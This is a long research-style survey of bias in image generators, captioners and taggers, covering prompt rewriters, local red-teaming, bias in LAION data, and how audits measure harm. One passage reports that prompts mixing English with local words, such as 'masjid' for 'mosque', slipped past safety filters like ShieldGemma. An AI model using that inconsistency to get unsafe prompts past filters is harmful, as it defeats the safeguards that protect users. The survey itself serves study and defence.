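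Chatbots make similar associations in text. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* reports that the chatbot Grok, asked to name someone doing manual scavenging, suggested "Ramesh Valmiki". Manual scavenging is the clearing of human waste by hand, which Indian law forbids, and the surname belongs to communities that others have forced to do it. Gemini, polishing an email from "a Dalit researcher", deleted the word "Dalit". These are single answers, but they are relevant to image generation because many commercial generators use a language model to revise prompts.

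### Symbols that the rewriter adds

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (September 2026) is a large-scale audit of the step that rewrites a prompt before it reaches the image model. Most earlier studies looked only at finished pictures, so they couldn't tell whether a symbol such as a sombrero came from the image model or from the rewritten prompt. The researchers, most of them at the University of Zurich, built a set of prompts called WORLDVIEW to find out.

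1. They wrote 280 short English prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", with 20 in each of 14 areas, including housing, politics and religion.
2. They submitted these without naming a place, to record each system's default.
3. They added a place to every prompt and translated it into a language spoken there, as in "a living room in Italy" in Italian. Native speakers checked the translations. With 31 pairings of place and language, in 15 languages, this made 8,680 more prompts and 8,960 in all.
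4. They sent every prompt to DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and saved both the pictures and the rewritten prompts.

DALL-E 3 refused 152 of the prompts and GPT Image 105, mostly political scenes in non-Western or authoritarian countries. Imagen refused none.

The researchers first measured how much naming a place changed the rewritten prompt. The score was 1 minus the cosine similarity between the rewritten default prompt and the rewritten prompt with a place. The United States had the lowest scores, from 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, and the United Kingdom had the next lowest. Finland had the highest, at up to 0.47, and Middle Eastern and North African countries scored nearly as high.

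Language explains only part of this. The American and British prompts were in English, like the defaults, but Germany came third with prompts in German. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, because a living room in Cairo ought to differ from the default, and the score doesn't measure whether the difference is sensible.

The second measure, the flattening score, is therefore based on the words the rewriter added. It averages prevalence, the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of one place, and spread, the share of prompts that contain at least one of that place's ten most distinctive words. The three Swiss versions (one for each language) scored above 0.48, and Finland with prompts in Swedish reached 0.55. In Swiss and Nordic prompts, only 15–22% of the added words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77–96% of the prompts, as the rewriters added snow,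 pines and chalets to scenes about almost anything.

The ranking uses the ordinary average of prevalence and spread, which is a doubtful choice. The researchers hold that flattening requires both to be high, and they say they chose this average to penalise places that score high on only one. An ordinary average does not do this, because a high score can make up for a low one. For example, using invented values, a place with a prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.92 averages 0.55 and ranks above one with 0.45 and 0.60, which averages about 0.53. The square root of the product penalises imbalance and would reverse the order, giving the first place 0.41 and the second 0.52. Switzerland and Finland may therefore not be the most flattened places, though the words still appeared in nearly all their prompts.

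The words were familiar. Egypt got "pyramid", "sphinx" and "hieroglyph", Mexico got "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus", and Saudi Arabia got "desert" and "palm". Similar words appeared in all three systems, which come from two companies. The scores measure only how narrow the vocabulary is and don't distinguish harmless words, such as "fondue", from insults.

To test whether the rewriting causes stereotyped pictures, the researchers used two open image models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They gave each model both the original prompts and GPT Image's rewritten versions, and kept all other settings the same. The test covered only English prompts, for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A vision-language model then described every picture so the researchers could calculate the same scores from the descriptions.

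The average flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of Britain, only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception because both image models already drew bindis (forehead dots) and curry from the original prompts, though the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

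Only the wording changed in the experiment, so the rewritten prompts must have made these two models draw more stereotypes. The rewriter's contribution within GPT Image is less clear, because GPT Image's own image model might draw pubs even if the prompt didn't mention them. Across the three commercial systems, on average only 33–46% of the distinctive things in the pictures were also distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The rest must have come from the image models or from the software that described the pictures. The rewriter is one cause among several, but it is unusually easy to inspect because it leaves a written record.

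### Harms that local testers found

Developers can check for kangaroos because the stereotype is well known. *Going PLACES* looked for harms that people at AI companies don't know about. Google DeepMind and its partners recruited students at four universities in Cape Coast, Ghana; Kano, Nigeria; and Mangalore and Phagwara, India. They avoided capitals and the largest Indian cities. The surviving records identify 524 students, but the true number is higher because many entries from Mangalore have lost their labels.

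The students attended workshops on AI safety and then spent up to 12 weeks writing prompts that seemed harmless but might produce harmful pictures. This deliberate search for failures is called red teaming. Several older models produced 12 pictures for each prompt. The students marked the harmful ones and explained why, and their lecturers checked the entries. They submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures. The work was unpleasant enough that about 39% of the students in Phagwara used the counsellor the project had paid for.

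The submission form offered the usual categories, such as violence, hate, stereotypes and sexual content. If none of them fitted, students could choose "Other" and describe the problem. The researchers analysed these comments from Ghana and India, but not those from Nigeria, where hardly anyone had written any.

Many comments concerned religious rules. Students objected to pictures of people entering a Hindu temple in sandals and of a Sikh man smoking in front of the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Other comments concerned manners. A prompt for Indian children greeting their elders with respect produced a child shaking hands, but the student expected the child to touch the elder's feet. A man in another picture waved with his left hand, which is rude in parts of Ghana. Some pictures showed bad omens, such as a black cat crossing a road, or broken taboos, such as fishermen from Ghana's Ga people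 working on a Tuesday.

It isn't obvious that a generator should avoid all of these. Someone who asks for a man smoking at the Golden Temple has requested the offensive content, and someone who asks for a black cat presumably wants one. The greeting and the wave are different because the users requested nothing rude and the models produced the wrong gesture. The researchers leave open how a model should respond in either case.

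The students also found failures of known kinds that few outsiders would have thought to test for. When given the prompt "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery", which refers to one of Ghana's peoples, the model drew a white man operating on a sheep. Prompts for ordinary homes and streets produced images of poverty and dirt, sometimes even when the prompt implied a good education. Pictures of "Pakistani men" and Kashmiris associated them with violence.

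These results can't show how common any failure is, because the students were looking for failures and submitted only what they found. They were also younger and better educated than most people around them. The best evidence that local testers add something is a comparison with an earlier online contest that used the same form. An estimated 57% of the contest's participants were North American, and only 83 prompts appeared in both collections. A culturally specific term appeared in 74% of the contest's prompts and 58% of the students', but the contest's terms were more often about art. The students wrote more about food, places, rituals and social life.

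Their prompts also exposed a weakness in filters. Many students mixed English with a local language, as is common in local conversation. In one case, a filter flagged "A man serving raw pork in a mosque" as unsafe but passed the same sentence with the word "masjid". Google's ShieldGemma passed about 39% of the mixed prompts that it flagged in English translation. However, it also flagged some mixed prompts that it passed in English, so the share it flagged overall fell only from 5.5% to 4.9%. Another filter, Perspective, flagged almost the same share in both versions. Mixing languages made the filters inconsistent, so someone who keeps trying different words could still get an unsafe prompt through.

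### Whether a picture needs symbols

One defence of these pyramids and sombreros is that symbols help viewers recognise a place. A living room in Helsinki looks much like one in Toronto. If a user asks for a living room in Finland and gets one that could be anywhere, the image doesn't fully meet the request, and adding snow outside the window is an easy way to show the location. Tourist boards and film-makers use symbols in the same way.

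Some of the people who complained about stereotypes would agree. An Indian participant in the study by Qadri and colleagues criticised pictures of children eating in Varanasi because nothing in them was recognisably Varanasi. The participant who disliked the dusty street in Peshawar wanted old woodwork and frescos, which are also symbols of the city. They wanted symbols that residents would choose, but the models produced either no symbols or ones that a tourist might pick.

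The objection holds for a single picture, which has room for only a few details, but not for a hundred pictures. If a sombrero appears in ten of a hundred pictures of Mexico, viewers learn something about the country, and the other ninety can show a dentist, a traffic jam or a school play. If it appears in all hundred, viewers get the false impression that Mexicans wear sombreros in everyday life. A model can make pictures recognisable without repeating the same few objects, because any place has many things that identify it, including shop signs, number plates and light switches.

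The symbols also don't always add information. The user who asked for an Indigenous American in a cap had already identified the person, and the feathers replaced the cap that the user wanted.

Image models seldom reduce the United States to a few symbols. In WORLDVIEW's tests with the open models, the original prompts produced nothing culturally distinctive for the country, even though cowboys and diners are familiar American symbols. One reason is that the default already looks American. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports that prompts naming no country drift towards a modern American look. A model with that default has to add something to make a kitchen look Egyptian, but nothing to make it look American. The defender is therefore right that the symbols have a function, but models rely on them so heavily only because the default is so narrow. Removing the symbols isn't enough. *Exposing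 Blindspots* also found that repeated editing made cultural details fade from pictures, while the standard automatic scores stayed level or improved.

Variety doesn't excuse a hostile association. A model could draw Dalits in twenty different jobs, a wider range than before, and every job could still be degrading. A viewer can also see what is wrong with a picture like the one with the "Bhangi Colony" banner without comparing it to a hundred others.

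People from the same community also disagree about which pictures offend, which makes the harm difficult to measure and correct. Ghosh treats the pictures of Dalits at protests as a stereotype. The Dalit academic in the South Asian study complained that other models' pictures of Dalit life left out its songs, dances and culture of resistance. Both can be right, because protest is only part of Dalit life, but a developer who simply added or removed protests would disappoint one of them.

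Social status affects who notices a problem. Ghosh points out that Indians who study or build these systems are more likely to be high-caste, and may see nothing odd when a system depicts Indians by default as people who look like them. A panel of Indian reviewers could therefore approve pictures that most Dalits would object to.

Some followers of a religion may not observe a rule that seems to apply to all of them. *Going PLACES* lists a picture of a Bengali couple eating meat at Durga Puja as a violation. This autumn festival coincides with Navratri, nine days when many Hindus in northern India give up meat. But many Bengali Hindus celebrate Durga Puja with mutton and fish, so a filter that enforced the northern rule would block pictures of their celebrations.

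## Whether biased outputs only reproduce the training data

When an image generator draws nearly every judge as a man, its developer can blame the training data. Stability AI, which distributes Stable Diffusion, told reporters for Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) that AI models have biases "representative of the datasets they are trained on." A defender can also argue that the datasets consist of pictures of the real world, where most nurses are women and most pilots are men. On this view, a model that draws nurses as women is accurate, and its developers have nothing to correct.

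The argument that biased outputs only reproduce the training data works only if models copy their data faithfully and the data are a fair record of the world. It has some force, because a program that learns from examples should pick up the patterns in them, and a model that showed as many male nurses as female ones would misrepresent the profession's gender balance. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

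### How well the data predict the models

LAION's image datasets don't record who appears in their pictures, so for years people could only assume that imbalances in the data caused the biases in models trained on it. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled everyone their software could find in one of these datasets.

1. They used a copy with about 376 million image-text pairs and ran a detector that drew a box around each person. After dropping boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, they had 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million pictures.
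2. Three vision-language models labelled the perceived gender in a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes, mostly ones on which all three models agreed, and used them to train and test a classifier.
3. For perceived race and ethnicity, they started with pictures whose captions contained words linked to one of seven groups, such as the names of countries. They again kept boxes on which the three models agreed, and trained a second classifier.
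4. The two classifiers then labelled every box.

The gender classifier scored 97.2% on its test pictures, but the three models had labelled those pictures, so the score mainly shows that it had learned to reproduce their labels. Comparisons with human labels are more informative. The classifier matched them 95% and 90% of the time in two other datasets. Two people also labelled 648 of the LAION pictures, and the classifier never called someone male whom they called female, or the reverse. It did sometimes guess gender from clothes when the person was mostly hidden.

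Race was harder to label consistently. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa averaged 0.64 between the classifier and the people, and 0.65 between the two people. The classifier was therefore about as reliable as a person, though people were not very reliable at this task.

With these labels, Girrbach and colleagues could compare the data with the models. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", mostly from a list used in *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024). To measure dataset bias for each word, they found the captions containing it, kept the pictures that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

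They measured CLIP's bias with the same kind of *d* that Wolfe and colleagues used for objectification. Here, *d* was a word's average similarity to pictures of women minus its average similarity to pictures of men, divided by the standard deviation. For Stable Diffusion, they generated up to 100 usable pictures per word with prompts like "A picture of a sailor" and calculated the share that showed women.

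The models tended to associate a word with men if it appeared mostly with men in the data. A straight line fitted to this relationship explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words in CLIP, depending on which photographs the researchers used to test it, and 63% and 64% in two early versions of Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as explaining 60–70% of gender bias. More flexible curves explained only one to three percentage points more.

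This is good evidence that these models' gender bias comes largely from their data, but it is a correlation, and nobody retrained the models on rebalanced data to see whether the bias went away. The Stable Diffusion models had also learned from parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to resemble LAION-400M. The unexplained part of the bias may come from indirect associations between words, from the training process, or from noise, since some words had only about a hundred captions.

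The finding that the data explain two-thirds of these models' bias applies only to gender. The researchers call their results for race inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of non-white people.

A close linear relationship also doesn't mean that a model reproduces the proportions in its training data. Suppose women appear in 45%, 35% and 25% of the training pictures for three jobs, and in 40%, 20% and 0% of the generated ones. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so the training data would explain 100% of the variation, even though the model generates no pictures of women for the third job.

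### What web pictures record

Girrbach and colleagues used the same annotations to measure how often each group appeared in pictures with crime-related captions. They selected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of those pictures with its share of the whole dataset. People perceived as Middle Eastern appeared 206% more often than expected, or about three times as often. Black people appeared 51% more often, and men of all groups 57% more often. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. Because the comparison accounts for each group's share of the dataset, the rarity of some groups doesn't explain these differences.

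These figures reflect which pictures people published and the words they chose for them, not crime rates. The person shown with a crime word may have committed the crime, suffered it, reported on it or played a detective on television. News sites publish photographs of people being arrested but rarely of their everyday lives. LAION-400M's captions are in English, so many of its pictures of the Middle East probably come from foreign news organisations, which have more reason to cover a bombing than a wedding. Even if every report were accurate, the dataset would not be a representative sample of people's lives.

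The classifier may also account for part of the 206%. It was trained on pictures whose captions named particular places, so it may base its labels on headscarves, uniforms and deserts as well as faces. A man in a war report would then be more likely to get the label "Middle Eastern" than the same man in an office.

Caption writers also tend to mention what they find unusual and leave out what they expect readers to assume. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics in LAION's pictures but only 30% of the male ones. In a model's training data, the word "mechanic" with no stated gender is therefore paired mostly with pictures of men, even if the dataset contains many female mechanics.

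LAION also differs from the world's population in simpler ways. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) sampled about a million links from the cleaned version of the dataset. Fewer than half still led to a usable image, and these images contained 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. One classifier labelled 57–61% of the faces male, and another more than 70%. Both labelled 50–60% of the faces white, and in both sets of results people aged 20 to 39 were heavily overrepresented. Women were overrepresented among young adults and men among older people. The multilingual half of the dataset was slightly more racially diverse than the English half, but even more male.

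The audit also found that an automatic classifier was more likely to label men's faces as angry and women's as happy. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association, the association was 0.42 between men and anger and 0.19 between women and happiness. Some of this probably reflects what people post, since advertisers like smiling young women. But the classifier was right only 66.4% of the time on its own test set. If the people who labelled its training pictures read the same frown as angrier on a man, the classifier will have learned to do so too.

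The two gender classifiers give different results, which shows that all these percentages are rough, but the results point in the same direction. Consistent with this, Guilbeault and colleagues found that the growth of images across the web makes gender bias significantly worse.

Some older datasets contained labels that clearly expressed only contempt. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) examined 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from MIT and New York University whose categories, like ImageNet's, came from WordNet's nouns. It found racist and sexist slurs among the category names. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the N-word, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester".

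The creators withdrew the dataset within days of press inquiries, apologised, and asked other researchers to delete their copies. In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020), they blamed the automated procedure that had collected the data. They said the pictures were so small, at 32 pixels square, that even checking them by hand might not catch every offensive one.

Prabhu and Birhane found a similar problem in Tencent's ML-Images dataset, which still had at least 315 of the 1,593 person categories that ImageNet's team had rejected, including "bad person", "mamma's boy" and "fornicatress". A model that learned to apply a slur to a photograph would reproduce its data accurately, but all it would have learned about the world is that people use the slur.

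### Comparing the pictures with the workforce

Stable Diffusion's pictures of workers can exaggerate the demographic imbalances of the real workforce. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 generated faces for each of ten occupations with US labour statistics. The paper's method classified 99% of the generated software developers as white, compared with 56% of real ones, and all of the generated nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants as women.

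American cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but the model drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. Because the model reversed the real difference, exaggeration can't explain the result. Chefs have more prestige and earn nearly twice as much as cooks, so the model seems to have picked up an association between whiteness and status.

Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP to assign each face to the group whose average portrait it most resembled. A face only slightly closer to the white average counted as fully white, which may have pushed some results towards 0% or 100%. Bloomberg used software to classify skin tone, but avoided this problem for gender by having reporters look at all 5,100 of its pictures, 300 for each of 14 jobs and three words related to crime.

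| Prompt word | Stable Diffusion's pictures | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | About 3% women | 34% women |
| Fast-food worker | 70% darker skin | 70% white |
| Social worker | 68% darker skin | 65% white |
| Inmate | More than 80% darker skin | Less than half people of colour |
| CEO, lawyer | More than 80% lighter skin | More than 80% white |

The figure for judges is the clearest, because the others compare skin tone with race. The figure for inmates is the least reliable, because it uses Federal Bureau of Prisons data, and Bloomberg also reports that state prisons hold Black Americans at nearly five times the rate of white Americans. The last row supports the defence, since the pictures of chief executives and lawyers were about as white as the real professions.

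Those tests used early models, and later versions did not steadily improve. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion to make 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. On average, the share of women in the pictures was below the share in the US workforce by 27 percentage points for version 1.5, 28 for version 2.1, 31 for SDXL and 20 for SD 3 Medium.

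Much of the bias the researchers found does not exaggerate real gender imbalances. In ten jobs where they expected a female majority, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. About 92% of American hair stylists are women, but only 31% of the hair stylists SDXL drew were women. A model that exaggerated the real imbalance would have drawn almost no male hair stylists, so these models seem to have a general bias toward drawing men.

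The 57.6% figure may be too high because Gupta and Brown classified gender with DeepFace. That tool put the share of men in LAION-5B above 70%, while the other classifier put it at 57–61%. If DeepFace labels too many people as men, the true figure could be below half. One of the researchers checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48, which is reassuring, but the sample was small. An error of this size couldn't account for SDXL's results for hair stylists.

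The best evidence against treating these pictures as reports on the world is that the models' outputs contradict one another. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compared six openly available generators, using hospital jobs as a case study. Qwen-Image and SDXL generated men very often, while FLUX.1-dev generated women in most roles. These patterns can't both be accurate, and a user who sees only one model's pictures can't tell whether they are.

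### When prompts don't match captions

Comparisons with the workforce can't show whether the model or its data introduced the error. Seshadri and colleagues therefore compared pictures generated by Stable Diffusion with pictures from LAION, its training data. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned the job and generated 500 pictures for each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They defined amplification as |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|, where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* is the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers, women made up 25% of the training pictures and 10% of the generated ones, so amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points.

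The average of 12.57 points overstates how much the model worsened the bias in its data, because the prompts didn't mention gender while more than half of the captions did. Captions mention gender most when the person's gender is unexpected. Among pictures of engineers whose captions gave no gender, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the model's output. The researchers repeated the comparison with captions and prompts that were more alike.

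| Training captions compared | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the job | Short, neutral | 12.57 points |
| Without gender words | Short, neutral | 8.66 |
| Most similar to the prompt | Short, neutral | 6.76 |
| Similar and without gender words | Short, neutral | 4.35 |
| Any that name the job | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
| Without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

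Better matching removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. The 0.68 is less meaningful than it looks, because a prompt that includes "female mechanic" already specifies the gender. The 2.05 is a fairer test of how the model behaves when no gender is specified, although the captions still contained other details, such as clothing. Neither figure was zero, and the difference was statistically significant.

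The formula also leaves out some errors. Seshadri and colleagues excluded jobs that leaned towards one gender in the training pictures and the other in the generated ones. That is a sensible way to define amplification, but the score would not rise if a model depicted a mostly female job as mostly male.

The rebuttal still makes it much harder to claim that most of Stable Diffusion's gender bias comes from the model rather than its training data. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about Bianchi's results, which show a gap between the pictures and the workforce but not where that gap arose.

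But this rebuttal gives little support to the claim that the pictures are accurate. According to the labour statistics that Gupta and Brown used, 16% of American engineers are women. LAION's pictures of engineers had a higher share of women than that, and Stable Diffusion's had a lower one. If the model drew few women because pictures of women seldom have captions without gender words, its proportions came from how people write captions rather than from who works as an engineer, and copying the captions more faithfully would not make its pictures a better guide to the profession.

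### Choices after training

Even with the data and the trained model fixed, the bias can change. Roos and colleagues varied the settings that control how a diffusion model turns noise into a picture. One of these is the guidance scale, which determines how strongly the prompt affects the result. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program combines them:

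guided prediction = prediction without prompt + (1 + *w*) × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

When *w* is 0, the program uses only the prediction made with the prompt. A larger *w* pushes the picture further towards the prompt, which usually makes it clearer and more typical. If the typical lawyer in the data is a man, a larger *w* is likely to produce more male lawyers.

The researchers tested this on training sets whose bias they had chosen. In one, 90% of the pictures of each handwritten digit had a matching background colour. With low guidance and few steps, a model trained on this set used the matching colour less often than it appeared in the training data, but with more guidance the model used it more often.

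The number of steps also affected the share of men in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. For "A portrait photo of a lawyer", that share ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women appeared in between one in 77 and about one in 20 pictures. As the number of steps increased, an automatic quality score levelled off while the share of men was still rising. The effect is small compared with the overall bias, but whoever chose the settings is responsible for it.

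Design choices also affect bias. CLIP models of different sizes trained on the same LAION data labelled very different shares of Black men "criminal", and prompt revision can add stereotypes before the prompt reaches the image model. Developers also choose the training data. Stability AI told Bloomberg that it had removed pornography from LAION's data before training, so it was willing to change the data when it objected to the result. A company that filters its data can't claim that it had no part in the biases that remain.

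### Frequencies and individuals

Even if a developer fixed all these problems and built a model whose associations matched the real proportions exactly, that accuracy wouldn't justify applying the proportions to a particular person.

Suppose a set of hospital staff photographs shows 100 women, of whom 80 are nurses and 20 are doctors (invented figures). A tagger that can't tell the uniforms apart could label every woman "nurse" and be right 80% of the time, which is the best it could do from gender alone. The statistic is true and the label is a reasonable guess, but the tagger would describe all 20 doctors falsely because of the jobs other women do.

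People often make such statistical guesses without being accused of prejudice. Doctors, for example, use a patient's age to decide which tests to order, and the tests then show whether the guess was right. The tagger, however, presents its guess as a description, without indicating that it is a guess. It could instead return "person in scrubs", which would be true of everyone wearing them. Statistical guesses are easier to justify when someone needs an answer and has no other evidence, and a photo label is seldom that urgent.

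Generated pictures are different because the people in them don't exist. A picture of an imaginary male judge doesn't misdescribe any real judge, so the objection is to how a whole set of pictures represents a group. Some prompts still raise a problem. Bianchi and colleagues object to any request for "the face of a poor person", because poverty isn't a facial feature and the model can only depict it by using a kind of face to stand for it. Stable Diffusion produced dark-skinned faces, and still did so in most pictures when the prompt specified a white person.

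A generated picture of an imaginary person can affect a real one if someone uses it to identify a suspect. Bloomberg raised the possibility that police could use image generators to make composite portraits. A witness might remember a man's jacket and height but not his skin colour, and the generator would have to give him one. Even if its choices overall matched the make-up of the prison population, they would be no evidence about the man the witness saw. Nicole Napolitano of the Center for Policing Equity warned that such an image can convince people that they are looking at the culprit, even when the software has made up the face.

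## How audits measure these harms

In an audit, researchers run an image system on pictures or prompts and record the outputs. The result depends heavily on which ones they choose and what they count. Katzman and colleagues sorted the quantitative methods for studying image taggers into five approaches. Any of the five can measure any of the four representational harms, so readers can't tell from the method alone which harm the researchers meant to measure.

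### Five approaches to one harm

The table applies all five to demeaning labels, using Katzman and colleagues' examples.

| Approach | What the auditor does | Sign of a demeaning system |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Looks for tags or pairings judged unacceptable in advance | The label set includes racial slurs |
| Distribution | Compares how often different groups get each tag | White people get "beautiful" more often |
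| Performance | Compares accuracy between groups | "Human" is more accurate for white people |
| Perturbation | Changes one thing in a picture and checks the tags again | Adding a cheongsam, a Chinese dress, produces "costume" |
| Internals | Examines what the model relies on inside | "Janitor", on a person of colour, depends on facial features |

Checking for individual incidents works for harms that a single case can prove, such as Google Photos putting photographs of Black people in a folder labelled "Gorillas". The word and the photographs were objectionable only in combination, so auditors have to list the bad pairings beforehand, and they can't think of them all. A list of incidents also doesn't show how often they happen, or whether other groups are treated the same way.

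Comparing the distribution of tags across groups can reveal a harm even when every tag is correct, as when a tagger describes men by their jobs and women by their looks. It also works for words like "beautiful", which have no correct answer. However, the comparison can mislead if the pictures of each group differ in other ways. If most of the photographs of one group come from weddings, the tagger may apply "beautiful" to that group more often because of the clothes.

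Performance tests compare a system's outputs with a correct answer, so they miss outputs that are accurate but insulting. A perfect score can also indicate a problem. Katzman and colleagues describe a tagger that appears to identify everyone's gender correctly. This is impossible from appearance alone, so the score only shows that the test relies on the same assumptions as the tagger.

Perturbation, which means editing an image to see how the output changes, gives the best evidence of cause if the edit changes only what the auditor intended. Methods that examine a model's internals often use a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected a label. The map doesn't show why those pixels mattered, so the maps in Google's study of Indian bridegrooms left the errors unexplained.

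### Counting insults in captions

Wang and colleagues put several of these approaches to work on VinVL, a leading captioning system at the time. They used 17,360 pictures from COCO, a dataset with captions by paid workers, and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions, which takes its captions from alt text. They measured demeaning in four ways:

1. Count captions that contain words from lists of demeaning terms.
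2. Compare how often captions leave out darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people.
3. Count insults that depend on who is in the picture: "boy" for a Black man, "girl" for a woman, and an animal or a non-existent weapon for a Black person.
4. Count uses of "female" as a noun.

The count of demeaning words was very uncertain because many insults also have innocent meanings. Wang and colleagues therefore gave three figures. The lowest includes a word only if all its dictionary senses are demeaning, the middle one if its most common sense is, and the highest if any sense is. The figures were 7, 28 and 613 for VinVL's captions of Conceptual Captions pictures, and 0, 0 and 977 for COCO.

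The COCO captions written by human workers did worse than those generated by VinVL. The workers' captions had a middle figure of 58, and 178 of them contained an insult of the third kind, compared with 27 of VinVL's. Wang and colleagues think VinVL did better because its captions are less varied, so a low count partly reflects blandness.

VinVL left out darker-skinned people 1.1 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. The gap in the workers' captions was close to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the system may be amplifying the harm, but the margins of error are wide enough that there may equally be no amplification.

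They also warn that testing on a dataset doesn't show how a system handles scenes the dataset lacks. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, had workers label the people in 15,762 COCO pictures, and only 226 showed darker-skinned women. If a system produced insulting output for one in a thousand such pictures, a test on those 226 would have about an 80% chance of missing the problem.

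### The same workplace with a different face

In *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision*, Lui, Chia and colleagues (2023) tried to change only the apparent race of a person pictured at work.

1. They generated pictures of chefs, doctors, firefighters, mechanics and pilots with Stable Diffusion XL.
2. They used other software to find the person in each picture and mask them.
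3. They had the generator redraw the masked area four times, with prompts for a Black, Caucasian, Asian and Indian worker, and left the background alone.
4. They ran a race classifier on the results and kept only the sets in which it put all four people in the intended groups.

This produced 6,000 sets of four images. The researchers then asked three versions of CLIP, and a similar model called FLAVA, to name each person's job. When the wrong answers were easy to rule out, apparent race made almost no difference. When the options were closely related jobs, accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower for Black workers than for white workers, and 3.2 points lower for East Asian and Indian workers. Two of the CLIP models labelled Black chefs "line cook" about twice as often as they did white chefs.

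A chef and a line cook can look identical, so the forced-choice objection applies to the overall error rates, but it doesn't explain why the mistake is twice as common for one group. But the pattern wasn't uniform, as one CLIP model recognised Indian and East Asian doctors more often than white doctors.

Step 3 redraws the whole person, so the edit can change clothes and expression as well as race, and it sometimes changed the person's apparent gender. Lui and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller set with gender held constant, and the models ranked in the same order. Step 4 creates a subtler problem by removing anyone whose face the classifier can't clearly categorise.

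The study's summary score is also flawed because it uses a median, which takes no account of how bad the worst sets are. For each set, Lui and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the probability that the model gave to the correct job. They then subtracted the median of these standard deviations from 1, so a score of 1 means that race made no difference. FLAVA, for example, scored 0.983 overall but only 0.728 for doctors.

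### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a tagger puts a demeaning label on one in every 100,000 photographs of some group. An auditor tests it on 5,000. The chance of seeing no demeaning labels at all is

(1 − 1/100,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.951

or about 95%. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one, the auditor would need about 300,000 photographs. Meanwhile, a product that held a billion photographs of the group would contain about 10,000 of these labels.

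A test that finds no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three estimates this limit at 95% confidence by dividing 3 by the number of pictures tested. For 5,000 pictures, the limit is 0.06%, or 600,000 demeaning labels in the billion photographs. The test therefore leaves a wide range of plausible totals, from zero to 600,000.

Even this assumes that the test pictures are a random sample of what users upload and that errors are independent. In practice errors cluster, as they did in the gorilla folder, so ten pictures each of 500 people provide less evidence than one picture each of 5,000 people. Test photographs also tend to be sharper and better lit than those on people's phones.

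Comparing two groups takes far more data. To tell a rate of one in 100,000 from one in 200,000 with reasonable reliability, an auditor would need nearly five million photographs of each group. Auditors can instead search deliberately for failures, as the student testers in *Going PLACES* did. This finds rare failures much faster but can't measure how often they occur.

### Whose labels to use

To compare groups, an auditor has to assign people to them, using the same race and gender labels that critics say nobody can determine from a picture.

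OpenAI tested CLIP on FairFace, a set of 108,501 faces, mostly from Flickr. To build it, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, had three online workers judge each person's race, gender and age group. They accepted a label if two workers agreed. If all three differed, they asked three more, and discarded the picture if those workers disagreed too. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked the faces for which its predictions differed from the workers' labels. They left out Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they had found too few.

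Discarding the disputed faces makes the categories look more clear-cut than they are, and Lui and colleagues' classifier was trained on FairFace, which had discarded them. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) measured how consistently the racial categories of different datasets sort the same faces. On a kappa scale, where 1 is perfect consistency, Korean faces scored 0.96 and Icelandic faces 0.94. Filipino faces scored 0.47, and faces of the Baloch, a people of Iran and Pakistan, scored 0.35. Each sample had only 27 to 49 faces, but the differences are large. An audit that uses these categories is therefore much less reliable for the Baloch than for Koreans.

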